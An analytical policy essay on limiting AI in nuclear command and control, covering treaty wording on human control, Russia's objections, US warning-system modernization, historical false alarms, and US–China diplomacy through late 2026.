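| Option ranking | Unclear | Allows | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Order transmission | Forbids | Allows | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
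| Retaliation if leaders are dead | Forbids | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Forbids |

The two wordings differ most clearly on attack assessment. Judging whether an alert is real is plainly critical to informing a president, so the 2022 paper rules out leaving it to a machine. The US–China sentence allows it, since a person would still decide whether to fire. The 2022 paper is less clear on sensor fusion and option ranking. Sensor fusion also informs the president, but software has merged this data for years, and the three governments presumably didn't mean to end that. As for option ranking, a lawyer could deny that the order of the options is critical, because the president can read the whole list.

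The American report of 2026 can be read more loosely than the 2022 paper because it doesn't call for a human in each action. An officer who briefs the president on a machine's assessment might count as the human in the loop for "informing". The launch crews who turn the keys might count as the human in the loop for "executing", even if nobody checked the order before it reached them.

Only two of the five wordings exclude automatic retaliation after a country's leaders have been killed, though this ought to be the easiest case. Somebody has to switch such a system on beforehand, so a government could argue that this was the human decision and that the machine merely carried it out. The 2022 paper and the 2026 American report avoid this problem because they also cover "executing". Russia could keep Perimeter under its own wording if it counted switching the system on as "decisive" involvement.

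Fifteen of the 25 entries are unclear. Other readers would mark a few differently, and each government may have a precise but secret interpretation. India's column would match the US–China column exactly if South Asia Monitor's quotation is correct. The vagueness is greatest where automation is expected. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes a 2021 forecast by an American national commission that AI would automate some of the intermediate stages between the sensor and the weapon. Only two of the fifteen entries in the table's three middle rows forbid such automation.

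### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked states for their views on military AI. Russia's reply covers military AI in general and doesn't mention nuclear command, but in it Russia objects to terms that any limit on AI in nuclear command would probably use. Russia considers it inappropriate to bring "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" or "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into the discussion. It also rejects "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". It argues that such categories "have no general relation to law" and only politicise the talks.

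Most of this came directly from the dispute over autonomous weapons. When Russia answered the UN's earlier request for views on those weapons, it set the same five requirements for a definition and listed the same eight methods of human control, nearly word for word. At that time it rejected only two phrases. It later rejected others, including the CCW chair's compromise, which most states were coming to accept.

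The objection is partly valid as a point about drafting. The United States also denies that human control is an existing legal requirement, and the table shows that the current phrases settle little. An undefined term has already weakened one agreement between Washington and Moscow. SALT I restricted "heavy" missiles without an agreed definition of "heavy". The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union didn't accept. Moscow then deployed the SS-19, which was considerably larger than the missile it replaced, without breaking the agreement.

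A phrase's lack of legal meaning today is a weak reason to keep it out of negotiations, because treaties can give words a legal meaning. States can also leave a term undefined, as they did in the NPT, which has been in force since 1970 and has never defined a nuclear weapon.

Russia's own account of human control is no more precise than the phrases it rejects. It calls human control "an important constraint" but lets each state choose the forms of control and allows "means other than direct control". Its eight methods include limits on types of targets, tests in realistic conditions, trained operators, supervision of how parts are made and discarded, and greater reliability, although "reliability" is among the words that Russia finds unsuitable for discussion. A fully automatic launcher could satisfy several items on this list if it worked reliably and its operators were trained. Russia does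 ask for a way to intervene and deactivate a system, but it would accept intervention by an "upper-level control system", which need not be a person.

The conditions for a definition look difficult to meet together. It must describe types of weapons and allow for future ones. Scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists must all understand it in the same way. It must not be open to interpretation as limiting technological progress, and it must not rest on functions alone. In 2024 Russia nevertheless produced a definition of an autonomous weapon that it considered accurate: a fully autonomous unmanned device, other than ordnance, that works "without any involvement of the operator". Read literally, this excludes any machine in which an operator plays even a small part. Russia can evidently accept a definition when it would restrict very little.

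The evidence that the delay is deliberate grew stronger during 2026. In a June paper, the Russian Federation (2026) called talks on restrictions premature until states share a consensual "basic language". Since consensus requires Russia's consent, Russia can decide when that condition is met. Agreement on terms might not change its position, because Russia had already said in its reply to resolution 79/239 that it saw no convincing reason for any new restriction on weapons that use AI. In November, Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", although nobody disputes its meaning.

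Russia's report to the NPT conference uses the phrase "human involvement and judgment", which is very close to language that Russia rejects elsewhere. Russia could consistently answer that it uses such words as political description and opposes them only as law, but this would mean that it accepts vague terms as long as they create no duty. Its objection to vague wording is a fair point about drafting and also a means of delay, and by the end of 2026 it seems to serve mainly as delay.

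### Defining the act instead of the technology

Negotiators could avoid much of this by defining a forbidden act rather than AI. A clause might bar any system from sending a nuclear launch order unless a named official has authorised that particular launch. It would apply to both Perimeter's fixed rules and a learned model, so nobody would have to decide which was AI. UN resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, takes a similar approach. The Indian think tank ORF paraphrases it as asking that such systems be incapable of autonomously initiating decisions on nuclear use.

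Russia has accepted part of the premise, arguing in its June paper that dialogue should focus on how militaries apply AI and not on the technology itself. It still refuses to define systems "through functions only", which is an obstacle, but a treaty could name both the forbidden act and the equipment it applies to, such as the networks that carry orders to silos and submarines.

Such a clause would settle the issue in the last row of the table and help with the one above it, but it would not address the first three. For example, a president could authorise a launch because a model had misclassified a test rocket as an attack, and still comply fully with the clause.

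The drafters could also require more human steps earlier in the process, still without mentioning AI, such as having two officers examine the sensor data before anyone tells a leader that an attack is under way. This would ensure that two people looked at the data but would do very little to control how they judged it. With a minute or two to decide, officers who trusted the software would probably confirm whatever it reported.

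The word "authorised" would also revive the old dispute on a smaller scale. A general who switched on an automatic system in the morning might be said to have authorised a launch it made that night, after his death. The phrase "that particular launch" is meant to exclude this case, so a government that wanted to keep such a system would object most strongly to that phrase.

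## Warning modernization since 2018 and the fear of limiting it

While diplomats argued over definitions, the United States began replacing much of the equipment that a broad limit on AI in nuclear command would cover. A treaty signed now would restrict systems that engineers are still designing, so the officers waiting for those systems have reason to be wary of it.

### What the United States is replacing

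General Stephen Davis, who commands the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, told the Senate that the president relies on command systems "built on Cold War-era architecture" (Davis, 2026, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). One example is the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 from which leaders could direct a nuclear war if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. The Air Force has only four, and has looked for spare parts in a retired NASA 747 to keep them flying. It plans to replace them with a new aircraft, the E-4C. It is also installing new radio receivers, merging its mission-planning tools into one program and developing a digital network that doesn't depend on satellites.

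The warning satellites are changing too. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The first of the program's 23 satellites was launched in 1970. A later generation, the Space-Based Infrared System, now does most of their work, and its own successor, Next-Gen OPIR, is behind schedule. *Sprint toward new missile-warning satellites begins with first contract award to Lockheed* (Insinna, 2018) reports that when Lockheed Martin won the first Next-Gen OPIR contract in August 2018, it was due to launch the first satellite in 2023. The first sensor arrived 13 months late, in August 2024, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. By mid-2025 the launch had slipped to March 2026 at the earliest, partly because of a Space Force launch backlog (Breaking Defense, 2025,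 *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026*). In October 2026 Albon wrote that the Space Force was still preparing to field its new generation of warning satellites. The first one designed for a polar orbit is due in 2028.

A second programme will add satellites much closer to the Earth. Today's warning satellites are few, expensive and about 22,000 miles up, according to *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver*, an explainer by GAO, Congress's auditors. The Pentagon wants at least 300 to 500 cheaper ones in low orbit, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. GAO warned in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) that the agency in charge had overestimated how ready some of the technology was, and that the Pentagon had no reliable estimate of the full cost. Launches resumed in July 2026 after delays, while Congress considered folding the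 agency into the Space Force, according to *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms* (Novelly, 2026). Each satellite lasts about five years, so a constellation of this size would need 60 to 100 replacements a year. A treaty that took ten years to negotiate would span two generations of satellites.

The latest official estimate, in the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), is that modernizing command, communications and early warning will cost $79 billion over the decade, about 8 percent of the $946 billion for nuclear forces as a whole. The $79 billion is probably too low, because CBO expects up to $129 billion in overruns across the nuclear programme and counts them separately. An earlier CBO estimate, reported in the Arms Control Association's *Projected Cost US Nuclear Arsenal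 Rises* (2021), was $94 billion over ten years, but it may not have covered the same things, so the two figures don't show that costs have fallen.

Much less is public about Russia and China. Russia launched the first of its new Tundra warning satellites in 2015 and has built a chain of new Voronezh radars around its territory. China is building its own network of satellites and large radars, and President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping. American officials believe that China wants to be able to launch on warning. This does not show that either country uses machine-learning models in its warning systems. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, found that official documents on AI in nuclear command were scarce even for the United States, the most open of the five nuclear-weapon states.

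### Where AI is in use and where it is planned

The best-documented American use of AI in this field is network defense. Davis told the Senate that his command is using machine learning to detect intrusions and attempts to overload its systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, also give cybersecurity as their example of continuing progress. They add that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. A model that detects intrusions doesn't assess missile attacks, so even a broad limit could reasonably exempt it.

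Judging from public documents, AI for missile warning is less advanced. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. She describes it as a technology that could help if it succeeds, not one that warning crews already rely on.

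A more ambitious project was still looking for a contractor in September 2026. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would combine video, satellite images, radar and secret intelligence reports into alerts, each with a confidence score. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. The project is for space and missile defence, not nuclear command, but the two share sensors. The Pentagon wants the software to be able to work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or automatically. The military's setup of the product would therefore determine whether a human has to approve anything, and a treaty couldn't settle that by listing permitted and forbidden programs.

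Commanders' statements go further than these projects. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Admiral Richard Correll, who heads STRATCOM, told a conference in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernizing nuclear command while integrating AI and autonomous systems. In the remarks Salem reports, Correll didn't specify where in nuclear command the AI would go. A year earlier, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's early AI projects, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. Yet he also quotes the previous STRATCOM commander promising to use AI to speed up decisions, which is hard to reconcile with his claim unless "directly" has a very narrow meaning. Shanahan did think it all but certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems that feed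 information into nuclear command.

Claims that a model already ranks nuclear options for a president, or that Russia has connected one to Perimeter, are still speculation.

### Why commanders want better warning software

The military case rests partly on competition. Correll argued in 2026 that the first nation to fully and responsibly harness AI for sensing, planning and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*).

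New missiles are a more specific reason. In September 2025 China unveiled the DF-5C, which Davis thinks may be able to put a warhead into a partial orbit and attack from an unexpected direction. Other new weapons glide and turn after their engines burn out. A satellite 22,000 miles up can easily detect the hot engine, but may then lose the cooler vehicle, which no longer follows a predictable arc. Satellites in low orbit could track it better, but each would detect it only briefly, so software would have to combine their sightings into one track. Several hundred satellites would also produce far more data than human analysts could examine in a few minutes.

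Better software might also prevent false alarms. Agahi describes a model that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, and another that would look for odd readings that indicate a broken sensor. Saltini adds that AI could automate more of the checking done before anyone alerts a leader. It might also spot launch preparations in satellite images, which would give more warning than any sensor that detects a launch only after the engines fire.

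Giving leaders more time is an attractive goal but harder to achieve. If software cut the crews' assessment from three minutes to one, a president with less than ten minutes to decide would gain two. However, confirmation would still depend on radar, and software cannot bring a missile into the radar's view sooner. Spotting preparations for a launch would gain more time, but the same preparations might be for an exercise.

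### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The three best-known nuclear false alarms had different causes, and AI would have helped with only some of them. Still, Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past false alarms, which seems to support the case for better software.

On 9 November 1979, American command centres received warning of a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning computers. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, which showed no attack, and called off the alert within minutes. A model trained to recognise attacks would probably not have helped and might have confirmed the alarm, because the simulation was designed to look like a real attack. Keeping tests off the live computers would have been better, and NORAD later built a separate facility for them.

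On 3 June 1980, displays at American command centres showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing and differed between centres. Bomber crews started their engines. A cheap computer chip had failed and was putting twos in messages where there should have been zeros. Software that looked for odd readings might well have detected the fault, but so would ordinary error-checking, which needs no AI and which commercial computer networks already used.

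On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko system reported one American missile and then four more. Its satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flame of rocket engines. A learned model might avoid this mistake if it were trained on enough such reflections, but Oko had been in service for only about a year, so there were few examples. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system, even though it rated its own warning as highly reliable. Better software might have prevented the alarm, but if it had made the same mistake, its better reputation would have made it harder for Petrov to dismiss the warning.

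### How far to believe an alarm

A calculation with invented numbers shows why even very good warning software can mislead. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in a million, the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. In a million days there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 101 would be real. More exactly:

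P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 percent

Suppose new software makes false alarms ten times rarer, cutting the daily chance of one from 0.0001 to 0.00001. The probability that an alarm is real would rise to about 9 percent. False alarms would occur roughly every 270 years instead of every 27, so a tired officer or a frightened president would have far fewer occasions to make a terrible mistake.

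Even so, ten of every eleven alarms would be false, and a crew that knew about the tenfold improvement might believe nearly all of them. Suppose that leaders using the old software would launch in response to 1 false alarm in 100, which would mean one mistaken launch in a million days. If they trusted the new software more and launched in response to 1 false alarm in 5, there would be two mistaken launches in a million days. The new software would make mistaken launches rarer only if leaders launched in response to fewer than 1 false alarm in 10.

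The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. The table compares a quiet day with a day in a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, old software | Alarm is real, new software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

In these numbers, whether there is a crisis matters much more than whether the software is old or new. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat. Leaders are likely to misjudge that context, because in a crisis they may greatly overestimate the chance of attack.

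A second sensor would help more than better software. Suppose radar also detects 99 percent of attacks and wrongly confirms only 1 in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. An alarm from both on a quiet day would then be real about 91 percent of the time, even with the old software. That figure holds only if the two sensors err independently. If a model merged their data into one confidence score, an error in the model could look like agreement between satellite and radar.

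### Why planners fear even a narrow ban

A narrow limit, which would not cover warning software, shouldn't hinder the American programmes, because none of the projects described in public would launch weapons automatically. Davis told the Senate that "a human is always in control". Military planners have seldom explained in public why they might still object, but their programmes and the history of arms control suggest some reasons.

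The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, but it also restricted early-warning radars, because a large radar that detects missiles might also guide interceptors. In 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to tear down a radar that the treaty prohibited. A limit on AI in launch decisions could similarly extend to warning systems, because software that assesses an attack also influences the decision to respond.

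Shanahan notes that the first draft of a State Department declaration on military AI repeated the broad 2022 promise of human control over "informing" nuclear decisions, but the final version didn't mention nuclear weapons. He doesn't explain the change, and fear of restricting warning software is only one possible reason. Western governments' complaint that UN resolution 80/23 understated the benefits of AI suggests a similar concern.

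The other fear is that a treaty would delay new software. FORGE, the Space Force's programme for the ground software that processes warning data, has moved to a faster purchasing route, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*. Programmes on this route develop software in small, frequent releases. The defense secretary made it the preferred route for weapons software in March 2025. If lawyers had to check every release against a treaty, the programme might lose much of the speed it gained. Even a clause about launch orders could have this effect if cautious officials asked for a legal opinion on any software connected to the launch system.

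The fear that a ban would spread is better founded than the fear of delay. The first Next-Gen OPIR satellite fell three years behind without any treaty, so technical problems and launch backlogs are the more obvious threat to the schedule. But the radar precedent is less alarming than it looks, because the rule was part of the original 1972 treaty and both governments accepted it. American negotiators could ask for a clause that expressly exempts detection and tracking, and the Senate could refuse to ratify a treaty without one.

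Correll's argument about gaining an advantage over rivals doesn't apply well to false alarms. If Russian software made fewer mistakes, Americans would be safer too, because Russia would be less likely to launch in error. Washington and Moscow recognised this shared interest in 2000, when they agreed to set up a centre in Moscow to exchange launch data, although it never opened. A wide ban that kept learned models out of warning systems might leave both countries with more false alarms, which gives planners a better argument against it than the one about advantage.

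### The case for limiting warning software first

Critics of AI in warning reply that the benefits depend on the software working during a large nuclear attack, which nobody has ever observed. There is plenty of data on missile launches, because the Defense Support Program watched for them for more than fifty years and detected Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Developers can therefore train a model to recognise a missile much more reliably than the start of a nuclear war. To train it to recognise a large nuclear attack, they would have to invent examples, and the model would learn what they expected an enemy to do.

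An enemy would also try to deceive an AI warning system. Saltini warns that AI systems have weaknesses older software doesn't, and that defences against people who exploit them are inadequate. An attacker who knew which signals a model relied on could disguise a real launch or trigger a false alarm. Shanahan adds that fake recordings of leaders and targeted disinformation could distort the intelligence a government uses to judge how tense a situation is. That judgement mattered more than the software in the calculation above.

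Automation bias makes both problems worse, because it weakens the human check that should catch the model's mistakes. Shanahan expects people to trust machines most when they are short of time and under great stress, although experiments on this have had mixed results. Saltini points out that people can also trust a model too little, and an officer might ignore a correct warning. Agahi supports her concern with a conventional example, the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the American military used AI to identify targets. Choosing a target is a different task from assessing an attack, so the example is relevant mainly as a warning about acting quickly on intelligence that nobody has checked properly.

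Errors can also pass from one system to another. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary intelligence and communications networks feed into them. Shanahan fears that a small mistake in one model could grow as other models use its output, and that leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. He therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI (models that produce text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options. He would first study each use and prohibit those whose combined effects proved too dangerous, rather than impose a general ban.

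The case for limits is much stronger for software that judges whether an attack is under way than for software that detects a broken sensor or a hacker. Saltini similarly finds AI most useful in narrow tasks with human oversight and a backup system. Negotiators could apply that distinction by requiring each state to keep one route from sensor to leader free of machine learning. Leaders would have an independent check on the AI, and engineers could keep improving the software on the other routes. Planners might still object, because the rule would regulate how warnings reach the leader and they would have to pay to keep an older system running beside the new one.

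## Distrust and the US–China statements, 2023 to 2026

American planners might accept a limit that exempted detection and tracking, but Russia or China would have to accept it too. That became less likely from 2023, as the last treaty capping American and Russian nuclear forces broke down and then expired, and China refused to join talks on a replacement. Yet in 2024 the United States and China agreed on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, and in late 2026 they were still discussing military AI.

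### The end of New START

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) attributes the suspension to problems with how parts of the treaty were working and to American conduct that Moscow considered unacceptable.

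Inspectors had stopped their visits in 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never went back. Moscow promised to stay within the treaty's limits anyway, and Washington made a similar voluntary commitment, according to the Russian statement reported by BusinessDay. For three years the caps therefore depended on two promises and on satellite observation, which would not help verify limits on command software.

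In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for at least a year after the treaty ended. President Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted talks that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow announced that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under it, a phrase that TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency, repeated a week later. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov then said that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*

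### Whom each government blames

In its *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States argued that the obstacle was China's and Russia's failure to engage in serious arms control, "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". It said that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the Cold War, and that Russia had tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater weapon while the committee was meeting.

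Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, repeated the charge in Geneva the day after New START expired. Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* quotes him on "serial Russian violations" and a Chinese arsenal with "no limits, no transparency, no declarations". He also accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he forecast China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and claimed Russia was supplying material for them. Kimball's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (2026) quotes an earlier remark by Secretary of State Marco Rubio that real arms control was impossible without China.

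Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's end. It complained that the Americans never formally answered Putin's offer, and called their silence "erroneous and regrettable". In this account, Moscow leaves out Russia's suspension of the treaty. The offer covered only the treaty's numerical limits, so it would not have brought inspectors back.

Beijing has long argued that the two countries with by far the largest arsenals should cut first. The day after New START expired, it repeated that it did not plan to join disarmament talks, according to Arab News' *US says new nuclear deal should include China* (2026). American figures partly support China's argument, since a Chinese arsenal of just over 1,000 warheads in 2030 would still be smaller than the force of more than 1,550 that the United States can already deliver. But the American complaint about secrecy would apply to an arsenal of any size,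 because a government that declares nothing about its warheads is unlikely to open its command posts.

The United States hasn't been consistent about checking compliance either. In its 2025 statement, it praised verification as a way to stop one side from cheating for strategic advantage, but it also said it had voted against a UN group of experts on verifying disarmament because it thought the group would cost too much.

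### From Geneva to Lima

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. That month their arms control officials also met in Washington, for the first such talks in almost five years. Shortly before the AI talks, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western pledge that humans would control nuclear decisions. The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint text. The American side raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions.

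In July 2024 China suspended the nuclear talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to nuclear weapons or AI. A treaty on nuclear command would need years of meetings between experts, and either government could cancel those meetings to punish the other over something else.

Four months later, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement, which the White House published in its account of the meeting, had no legal force and no provision for checking compliance. Shanahan welcomed it as an important beginning but still thought a formal agreement to keep AI from authorising or carrying out launches was unlikely in the near term. In February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of agreement. She also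 saw signs that both countries were bringing AI further into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The statement allows this because it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The Washington dialogue

On 20 September 2026, President Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week without reaching a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

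Late that Friday night the White House nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is harmless, but it shows that the two governments could describe the same agreement differently within a day.

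Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to report. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Past experience with the existing military hotline is discouraging. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response. That may take days, but a president facing a missile alert has only minutes. The channel could still help with slower problems, such as when one side finds a malfunction in its own system and wants to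 explain it before the other side notices.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in New York that the new dialogue should keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

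In China's published account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article attributes this to Xi alone and mentions neither military AI nor nuclear weapons. It reports one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches to AI and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

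The claim of a military agreement comes from Bessent. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contains such an agreement, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work.

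Bessent's words refer to military action in general, which would include a nuclear launch, but they are looser than the Lima sentence. In Lima the presidents spoke of human control, whereas Bessent spoke of human involvement, which could describe someone who is only on the loop. His versions also differ in scope. A rule for "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a route, while a rule for major operations might not cover a drone strike. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell which version Xi accepted, if any.

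Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, since China's account is short and Xi's public remark is compatible with Bessent's account. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

### The summits on military AI

Governments also discussed human control at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. These summits produce political declarations that any government may endorse, so a single refusal can't block the text. China endorsed the first declaration.

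The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a *Blueprint for Action*. On nuclear weapons, it repeated the broad 2022 wording of France, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the blueprint, but China did not, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower Lima sentence, which China agreed with the United States alone. China's refusal in Seoul therefore can't have meant that it wanted machines to decide on nuclear war. China may have objected to another part of the blueprint, which covered much else in military AI. It may also have disliked Western wording that extends to the information behind a decision, or preferred to settle the matter directly with Washington.

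At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the declaration, *Pathways to Action*. Hiebert reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused. The declaration drew on a 2025 report by the summits' expert commission, which had recommended that no AI program should be able to authorise a nuclear strike. The Pentagon had just adopted a strategy of removing bureaucratic barriers to military AI, which is a more likely reason for the American refusal than the commission's recommendation, because three months later the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for the president's nuclear decisions.

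### Why the same limit looks different from each capital

Besides doubts about cheating, another obstacle is that a limit could favour one side even if both obeyed it. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States and Russia reserve the right to do so. A government that plans only to retaliate can take longer to decide, at least if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Washington, whose silo missiles are vulnerable, has more reason to value fast warning. Some American officials, however, doubt China's pledge.

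The American warning system is much more established than the Chinese one. A ban on machine-learning models in warning systems might hold China back more, because China would lose a way to catch up. American planners could also fear that a ban would make them lose their lead in AI. Each government could suspect that the other had proposed the ban for its own benefit.

China may worry more about American AI outside nuclear command than within it. Shanahan warns that AI able to find mobile missile launchers and submarines reliably could make a government doubt that its forces would survive an attack, and tempt it to fire first. The danger is greater for a country with a small arsenal, because it could lose fewer weapons and still retaliate. A treaty on command software would not cover such tracking systems. Beijing might therefore ask for limits on them in return, which would widen a narrow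 negotiation to include submarines and surveillance.

Trade adds to the suspicion. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he said that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Hiebert describes a similar reason for doubt on the American side, which is that China has supported some kind of ban on autonomous weapons on and off while its military has been trying to automate nearly every aspect of warfare.

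Even a government that kept its promise might fail to reassure the other. Shanahan points out that the mere belief that a rival is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising. If Chinese leaders thought American software would respond to an alert within seconds, they might prepare to respond just as fast, whether or not the software existed.

### Why distrust allowed a sentence

Governments can agree to treaties despite distrust. In *The next era of nuclear arms control* (2026), Rubio wrote that Cold War negotiators dealt with adversaries who had little reason to believe each other, and relied on constant systems to verify compliance. Limits on AI in nuclear command are harder to agree on because governments distrust each other and can't verify compliance.

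A simple calculation shows why this matters much more for a treaty than for a sentence. Let p be a government's confidence that the other side will comply, G its gain if the other side does, and L its loss if the other side cheats while it complies itself. Agreeing is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means:

p > L / (G + L)

As an invented example, G might be 5 and L might be 15 for a broad treaty that would remove learned models from warning systems. A government would then need to be more than 75 percent confident that its rival would comply. If inspectors could detect cheating early enough to cut the loss to 5, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. But a government with vulnerable forces might lose 45 if it were deceived, which would raise its threshold to 90 percent. That government's refusal could make the treaty fail even if its rival was willing to sign.

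For the Lima sentence, both G and L are small. Suppose the gain is 1, from a little reassurance and some credit for acting responsibly. The loss from being deceived might be only 0.1, because the sentence requires neither government to give up software it wants, and either can drop its promise the same day. The confidence needed is then about 9 percent, which even bitter rivals might have. The low loss explains the agreement, but it also means that two governments with very little trust in each other could have agreed to it, so the agreement is weak evidence of trust.

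The sentence was also easier to arrange than a treaty. The two presidents could agree to it in one meeting, even though the nuclear talks had been suspended since July. It didn't need inspectors, a long text or approval by two-thirds of the US Senate. The two governments are also organized differently for negotiating a longer agreement. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI and nuclear weapons in the same department, whereas the United States divides the work among several agencies and assigned its most recent talks to the Treasury.

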